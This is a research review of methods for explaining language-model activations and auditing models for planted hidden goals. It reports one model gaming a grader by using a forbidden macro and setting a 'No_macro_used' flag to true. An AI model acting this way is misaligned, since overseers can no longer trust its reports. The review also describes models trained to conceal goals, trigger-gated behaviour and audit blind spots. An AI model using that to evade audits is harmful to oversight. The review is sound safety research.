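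A correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found the answer in the other model's state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is angry, the answer may be the oracle's own inference about the user. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because an activation may represent something that the oracle cannot put into words.

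The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this problem because it doesn't use a question.

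### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to explain. They take an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. In that prompt, the researchers replace a special token's embedding (the vector that normally represents a word at the model's input) with a rescaled h. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, z.

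The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z without seeing h, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error,

E‖h − ĥ‖².

For vectors of length 1 this equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ), so only the direction of the guess matters.

Neither copy has ever seen an activation in place of a word, and the verbalizer at first writes nonsense, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. It also means that the verbalizer starts out imitating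 another model's guesses about what a model would be "thinking".

The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning. It writes explanations of each activation and earns a higher reward for those that give a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

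The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. That is a large improvement, but as in the toy network, the missing part of an activation can be the part that later layers depend on. The loss also contains no term for truth, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in it requires an explanation to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation.

### From rabbit to mouse

The best evidence that the sentences mean something comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every such mention to a mouse, and also changed "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

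Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text),

where R is the reconstructor. They then added this direction to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation (α ≥ 0.5), the model stopped writing "rabbit" and rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. However, the researchers count only about half of the attempts as successes, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

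A stricter version of the experiment failed in Opus 4.6. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the model's behavior, perhaps because its later layers take the planned rhyme from other tokens or layers. The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when applied at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the plan.

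Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the added direction might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation for the line's last token, replacing the reward with a penalty, and averaged the resulting direction over five explanations. Adding this direction at that token made odd answers much more frequent, more so than adding a random direction did. The edit did not name any number, so it must have worked through something that influences the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

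NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the message gave any obvious reason to. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language, and found such data.

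### Invented details

The same explanations include many false statements. In the rabbit example, the NLA quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They had another model extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and looking for independent evidence.

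The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. These differences in error were noisy, however.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found a worse trend. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index and measured both relative to the end of the warm start. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Writing defects account for part of the rise, and Anthropic's researchers also saw the writing get worse, but unsupported content increased too, by up to 11 percentage points. The two studies used different models and different judges, so it isn't clear whether Claude's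 NLAs really behave differently.

For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of claims. One text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a retrained NLA gave it variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These percentages may overstate how often the explanations are false, because a claim counts as unsupported whenever the text neither states nor implies it. For example, a claim that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" could be correct and still count as unsupported.

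Explanations with so many errors can still be informative. When another model saw only the explanations from the released NLAs, it correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's properties and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The names invented for Jonn Hart, for example, still indicate that the text is giving someone's real name.

### Identifying a state and describing its role

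Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern follows from what reconstruction rewards. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the state, and the second describes what it does. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation, the second can be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving ĥ closer to h, whether or not it is true. They compare the verbalizer to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up, which does not show that the witness is right about what the suspect did that night.

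They apply the same reasoning to the deletion test. Its claims were all about the input text, so they could only help identify the activation, and nobody tested claims about what the model was doing. Deleting false claims close to the topic worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. They interpret this to mean that claims closer to the topic help the reconstructor more, and that true claims help most because they are usually the closest.

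Two sets of explanations can differ greatly in content and still identify activations about equally well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner gave one natural language autoencoder (NLA) a warm start on implausible claims and compared it with an ordinary one. The two NLAs' final fractions of variance explained were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's.

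The editing experiments are relevant to the objection because, unlike the reconstruction score, their results depend on the model's own behaviour. In the earlier example of a network that replies to messages, s = +1 makes the reply warm, s = −1 makes it curt, and s is +1 only if the message contains the word "please". Suppose a verbalizer writes "the text is polite" for +1 and "the text is rude" for −1, and the reconstructor turns these sentences back into the right values. The FVE is 1. If the verbalizer swapped the two sentences, the reconstructor would learn that too, and the FVE would still be 1. Editing distinguishes the two cases, because changing "polite" to "rude" makes the reply curt in the first case, as expected, but warm in the second.

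So an edit that works as predicted is evidence that the words have roughly their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor, and that the state affects behaviour. It doesn't show that the explanation is right about what the state responds to. The first verbalizer passes the editing test even though s tracks the word "please" rather than politeness. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about the number experiment. The edited state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to choose even numbers, and the same edit could change the answer in each case.

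Another weakness is that Δ depends only on the two texts. If the verbalizer had invented the rabbit, the edit would have produced the same Δ, and adding it might still have made the model write "mouse". The experiment therefore tests how the reconstructor translates words into directions more directly than it tests whether the original explanation was true of that activation. A useful control would be to add the same Δ where the model has no plan to mention a rabbit. This doubt matters less for this poem, because Lindsey and colleagues had found planning in Haiku 3.5 without an NLA.

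### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines single claims in explanations from the released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model picked out specific claims and replaced each with a false one, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto then measured how much worse the reconstruction became, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original activation and 0 is no better than a match with an unrelated one. Reconstructions from the original explanations averaged 0.84.

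Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%. Paraphrasing whole explanations left the score at 0.75, but masking their content words cut it to 0.04. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the gist of an explanation and very little on particular details.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In one control, the activation was known to contain a topic, but the test detected it only 28% of the time. Repetition could also hide a claim's influence. The rabbit explanation mentions the animal more than a dozen times, so changing one mention would probably have had little effect.

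Probes gave some independent support. They recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, and Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activations. A safer conclusion is that those details are not in a form these probes can recover, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations.

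Denamganaï asked instead whether an explanation can help someone choose between competing accounts of the same activation. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader. It turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the one closer to the real activation won. The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives with one, two or four claims changed. With one claim changed, it won 60.2% (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which could be chance.

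One rival explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance replaced "trademark" with "copyright". On average, changing one claim in this way increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction was therefore affected more by a change in wording than by a false claim. An explanation from another conversation increased the angle by nearly 24 degrees, which is why comparisons with such explanations were so easy.

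These comparisons cover one NLA and at most 40 conversations, and the test depends on the verbalizer's original explanation being true. That is questionable, since Lek and colleagues found 92.6% of claims from the released NLA for the same model unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons may have been between two false claims, where even a reconstructor sensitive to truth would not necessarily have favored the original. This weakens the result as evidence about the reconstructor, but it hardly makes the explanations more trustworthy.

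Denamganaï argues that a human who has only the explanation would do no better than the reconstructor, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the test compares its output with the real activation. But a human who also read the conversation could settle every claim in this test. The test included no claims about what a model plans or intends, which can't be settled by reading a conversation.

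### Private codes

A false detail can also carry information, because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together and could learn to use "market" for something unrelated to markets. Dingeto looked for such private codes with small transformers trained on stories from a template. The template has slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLAs took as input the activation after the first three had appeared, so the true content was known exactly.

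In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at the market carrying a mirror. Changing the true word "Mia" lowered the reconstruction score by only 0.01, while changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered it by 0.10 and 0.11. The reconstructor was using the false details as a code. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of claims in the coded positions that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence on the score, so the drop was not just due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

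Nobody has found codes like these in the large NLAs. Paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French only slightly lowered the FVE of Anthropic's NLAs. Denamganaï had a model outside the pair rewrite the explanations, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in another conversation's explanation would. A few rewrites did much more damage, and the reason was not clear from reading them.

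But these tests can miss the kind of code that appeared in the template stories. A good paraphrase of "at the market carrying a mirror" still puts Mia at a market with a mirror, so a code that depends on which false claim the verbalizer makes would survive paraphrasing. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tried something similar, giving explanations from one open model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss from the swap was about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private conventions could explain some of that loss, but so could differences between the two models.

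### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues change the reward. They show that the best possible squared error for an explanation depends only on the average of the activations that fit it:

lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is that average. Suppose an activation can point left, right, up or down with equal probability. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2, as if the explanation had said nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps.

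This table gives the percentage of claims that the text did not support or contradicted:

| Model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The explanations stayed about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing defects. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and the new reward, like the old one, does not depend on whether a claim is true.

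Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model being explained. It adds small linear classifiers during training and penalises the model if they cannot recover chosen content from its activations. In the template stories, new NLAs then identified that content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a real but small language model, the verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A new probe recovered the same words much more reliably than the verbalizer did. RECAP covers only content that someone has chosen in advance, and its effect mostly disappeared within a few hundred further training steps after the classifiers were removed. It also guarantees only that the content can be recovered from the activations. Replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may not have been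 using the content.

Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to rank true accounts above similar false ones. This could work for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. For claims about a model's plans, researchers would first need examples in which they already knew the plan.

Šekrst and Geld want NLAs to report identifying and descriptive claims separately, and they suggest an easy test for the descriptive ones. Researchers would edit the claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the claim is unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would extend the rabbit experiment to many more claims, but the verbalizer that writes "the text is polite" would still pass, because its mistake shows up only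 on messages that have either politeness or the word "please" but not both.

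## What have tests on models with planted goals shown?

Claims about a production model's hidden goals are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models with a planted flaw, and test whether a method can find the flaw. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a hidden goal and another team tries to find out what it is.

Because researchers know which goal they planted, they can measure what an audit misses. Human auditors can attempt each audit only once, since afterwards they know the goal too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) instead used AI agents, which can start the same audit afresh many times. Researchers can then estimate a tool's value by comparing how often agents succeed with and without it.

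### A model taught 52 biases

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known game of this kind in 2025. The model's hidden goal is to do whatever it believes will score highly with reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on documents about an invented study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the hidden goal behind dozens of odd habits.

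*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic's agents, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, succeeded 13% of the time. They tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were key to success. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers also used this test while developing the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

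According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in these earlier audits depended heavily on the SAE's training data. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That would not help much with a real model if the data behind its flaw were extremely rare, or if no particular data caused it.

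These audits tested only whether SAE labels were faithful to the information the features carried. A label had to point the auditor towards a relevant topic, and the auditor could then confirm the suspicion by chatting with the model or reading the documents. The audit could succeed whether or not the labelled feature caused the behaviour.

### Finding the goal without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an NLA's sentences could replace the training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and gave them to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. Agents with the NLA and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method. Without the NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

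In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a case of known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they discovered. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

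NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and mostly looked there.

How to interpret the 12% to 15% depends on the scoring rule. A report wins if it establishes that the model knows of its biases as a documented phenomenon. It can do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data about such biases, or showing internal evidence that the model classes its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the clause on internal evidence because they thought the earlier grader gave such evidence too little credit. They then adjusted the rubric until the grader's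 marks matched their own on 22 reports. This seems reasonable, but the new clause rewards the kind of evidence that an NLA produces. A win also shows only that the model knows of the biases, not that this knowledge motivates it.

The result also depended on the layer. The NLA took its activations from just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and trying several takes a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning for one NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

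This audit tested whether the NLA's sentences were faithful to the information in the activations, and some doubt remains even about that. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had already absorbed the Oxford documents and could have mentioned reward models from memory, whatever the activation contained. The results varied by layer, which counts against this explanation, because a verbalizer for a later layer would presumably have absorbed the same documents. A more direct check would be to run the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned reward-model bias. The audit did not test causal use, because its score did not depend on any intervention.

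### AuditBench

One planted goal is a narrow basis for comparing tools. AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, that cover 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed it. To discourage confessions, they used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, or KTO, which also penalises bad ones.

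The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
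| Many varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied first words for the target's own reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, an auxiliary model wrote a diverse set of prompts, ran the target on them and returned the results to the agent. None of these tools examined the target's internals. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

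The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it would predict. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had supervised training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On both kinds of KTO-trained model, agents with internal tools did 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

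Some gains were much larger than these averages. When a document-trained model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, agents discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the tools that generate many prompts. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but a tool that made the target write user messages did. The target wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent its clue.

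AuditBench only indirectly tests whether the readings from SAEs, oracles and the logit lens are faithful to the information, because an agent can receive accurate evidence and fail to use it. In a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Steering changes the model, but the agents used it to draw out admissions, not to test what a particular state does. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

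Since every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and every agent makes ten guesses, the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the sabotage models had not learned to hide what they were doing.

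### Pando

An internal tool can also appear useful when its output merely prompts the auditor to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate these effects. Let D be a set of answers that the auditor has seen, V any reasons the model gives for them, W the output of an internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve in predicting Y, then

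0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer once everything else is known. If the model explains itself fully and truthfully, the tool has nothing to add.

Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled how truthful the models were. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule, a small decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons based on other facts, and a third had no training in giving reasons. An agent saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. These are the average accuracies in percent, with margins of error of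 about two points:

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Models with no training in giving reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
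| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking a model for its reasons worked best when the reasons were true. When they were false or absent, only the two gradient-based methods gave a consistent advantage. The simpler one measures how sensitive the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" is to each word of the input, then adds up the results over the words for each fact. The other, relevance patching, scores each fact's contribution in a related way. The accuracies considerably understate how well it identified the right facts, because agents could know which facts mattered and still get the thresholds wrong. On models with no training in giving reasons, it raised the score for naming the right facts (F1, which penalises both omissions and false additions) from 61.6% to 78.4%.

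To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined what their scores depended on in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19% for gradients, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and several SAE methods. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens. A car's colour is decodable whether or not the model uses it to decide, so auditors given these readings did no better than they would have with only the ten decisions.

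The logit lens and SAE outputs could be faithful to the information and still fail Pando's test. That test is closer to one of causal use, because the auditor must identify what drives the decision and predict new decisions. But the gradient methods passed it by measuring the influence of inputs. They can show that colour matters to the decision without showing what an internal state represents. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the auditor, but it gained only one or two more points of accuracy and found no new kind of useful signal.

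### Suppressing a planted goal

Of these studies, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, provide the most direct test of causal use. They first train a large dictionary of features, the atlas, jointly on four language models. For a new model with activation h, they fit a linear map D from the atlas's features z to that activation and keep what is left over:

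r = h − Dz.

Traces of an unusual goal in the new model should be in r, the part of its activations that the atlas leaves out, so the method looks for the planted goal by training a second, smaller SAE on r alone. The atlas by itself is not fully faithful to the downstream computation. Replacing the original activations with the atlas's reconstruction, Dz, changed the next-token predictions of the two new models, Mistral and Qwen, by KL divergences of 0.43 and 1.25 nats, respectively.

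Wu and Che planted three goals in each model: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were when the model expressed the goal than in control answers. A feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds for each model). With an ordinary SAE on Mistral, the best matching feature ranked only twelfth.

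Suppressing the six top-ranked directions while the model wrote its answers reduced the share of answers that expressed the planted goal from 100% to zero, for every goal in both models. So these directions together were causally relevant to the behaviour.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether an auditor could have discovered the goal. Wu and Che ranked the features using prompts they already knew would bring it out, and a real auditor would have to find such prompts first. The control prompts are also a weak check for side effects. The model never expressed the planted goal on them before the suppression, so a score of zero afterwards does not show that the suppression did no damage. Wu and Che note that this kind of suppression can make answers generic, and a model that writes only generic answers would also stop recommending a mousse.

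The result also does not show that the directions represent a goal. The top feature for the dessert was most active on phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse". Suppressing the directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. Both observations are consistent with a state that only helps the model write the brand's name. Researchers could test for a goal by checking whether the same directions matter when the model promotes the dessert without naming it.

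### How planting a goal can make it easier to find

Researchers usually plant a goal by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unrealistically clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that the average difference between the narrowly trained model's activations and the original model's can be enough to reveal the planted behaviour. When this difference is amplified and added to the activations, the model often produces text that reveals the behaviour. A tool that succeeds on such a model may only be detecting the narrow training, and might fail on a model that acquired its goal gradually.

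To find out how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters: a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military, and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in how well a tool worked were therefore unlikely to be due only to the strength of the behaviour.

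Activation oracles identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1%. When the researchers instead added the quirk to the data from the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers, accuracy was 10.8%. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the answers of a different model that already had the quirk. Accuracy averaged 16.3% for students, and 6.0% if the teacher had learned its quirk from extra training on preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suggest that students learn the quirk from ordinary-sounding answers and so don't pick up the traces of an unnatural training set.

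Researchers often mix unrelated text into the training data to avoid unrealistic traces, and earlier research had found that this reliably made planted behaviours harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues mixed relevant and unrelated data in equal amounts and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made no real difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied with the quirk and the base model. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between methods were not just noise.

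The strongest results generally came from comparing the quirky model with the original. The tools usually did worse without this comparison, and real frontier models often have no natural counterpart that lacks the flaw. Wu and Che's method reduces this problem by comparing a new model with several others, but it can't single out a flaw that all of them share.

Unrealistic training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 of Pando's models on the same hidden rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The original models had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation, and retraining restored much of it. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, it also worked better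 on those that had kept more of their original general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Pando's finding that the logit lens is no help may therefore partly reflect damage to its models.

The damage may also have affected Pando's comparison with plain questioning. Wang and colleagues show an original Pando model that gives no reasons when asked, because it had been trained to produce only "yes" or "no". An ordinary model would usually give some reasons, which an auditor might learn from.

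These relationships are only correlations, and their direction varies. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in a model that answers medical questions. They examined the resulting models with a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. This tool revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

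## Which sense of faithfulness does finding a hidden goal require?

Auditors of a model with a planted goal know there is something to find, but investigators of an ordinary model don't. The investigators have three jobs. The first is to find signs of a goal that are worth following up. The second is to establish, when a model has done something suspicious, whether a goal drove the action. The third is to decide, when they have found nothing, whether they can conclude that the model has no hidden goal.

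An explanation that is faithful to the information in a representation is enough to give investigators a lead on a hidden goal. To establish that the goal drove an action, they need an explanation that is faithful to causal use. They can conclude that no hidden goal is present only if the explanation leaves out nothing the model uses. Faithfulness to the downstream computation measures how completely an explanation meets that requirement, but even a perfect score covers only the inputs they tested.

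### A goal that is switched off

A hidden goal may affect behaviour only in some circumstances. Suppose a network's activation at one layer is (s, q, r). The entry s is the honest answer to a question, +1 or −1. The entry q is the answer that would serve a hidden goal, also +1 or −1 and independent of s. The entry r is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The later layers compute

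y = (1 − r)s + rq,

so the network answers honestly unless it meets the trigger. Researchers who know nothing of the trigger test only inputs without it.

On those inputs, causal tests such as ablating q or copying it from another run leave the output unchanged, because the network multiplies q by zero. Copying r changes nothing either, since r is 0 in both runs. But q can be decoded perfectly, so a full list of the activation's contents would include a second answer. This differs from the model's actual answer half the time, which is a good reason to look for circumstances in which the model gives the second one.

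A researcher could also expose the goal by setting r to 1 by hand. However, r never varies on the tested inputs, so the data would give the researcher no reason to choose it. Even if the researcher did, the resulting behavior might come from a dormant pathway like the one in GPT-2's MLP. Only a dormant goal can be switched on by a real input, so researchers would have to find such an input to be sure which one they have.

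This case for information assumes that the network computes q even when it doesn't use it. A network might instead compute q only after meeting the trigger, in which case none of the tested activations would contain it. Models hold plenty of information they don't use, but nobody has shown that inactive goals usually leave traces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide one encouraging example. They ran their NLA on the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, using nine prompts, some designed to bring out a bias and some generic, such as "What is your hidden goal?" Even on generic prompts, the explanations mentioned reward models and sometimes named the invented Oxford study, although the verbalizer may have supplied some of this from its own memory.

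A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to suspect a goal before they can train a probe for it. SAEs and NLAs don't need labels, which makes them better suited to finding leads.

### How good does a lead have to be?

A lead can be wrong in many details and still be useful if someone can check it. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing of the kind. Anyone can confirm from the script that the model used a macro, and the explanations add a hypothesis about why it set the variable to true.

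Researchers still have to justify a hypothesis. They can often test one about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching the training data, but Šekrst and Geld point out that there is no known answer to check against for a production model's hidden goals. So investigators are most likely to be left with an untested hypothesis in the cases that matter most.

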